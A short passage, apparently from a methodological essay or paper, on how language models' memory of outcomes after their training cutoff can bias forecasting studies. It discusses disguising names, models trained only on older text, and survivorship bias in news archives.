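The model has no memory of outcomes after the cutoff, so the 4-point drop there measures the useful information lost with the names. If names are equally informative in both periods, the other 6 points of the drop before the cutoff come from memory. Memory could contribute more than that, because the model may still recognise some of the disguised cases.

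Sarkar and Vafa prefer to avoid the problem by using models trained only on text from before the period under study. Some such models exist, including one whose training text ends in 1914, but they are much smaller than the leading models. *DatedGPT* (2026) proposes training that takes account of dates. Old text can still leak outcomes if someone chose it with later knowledge. For example, an archive of news about companies that still exist today would make small companies look safer than they were, because it leaves out those that failed.
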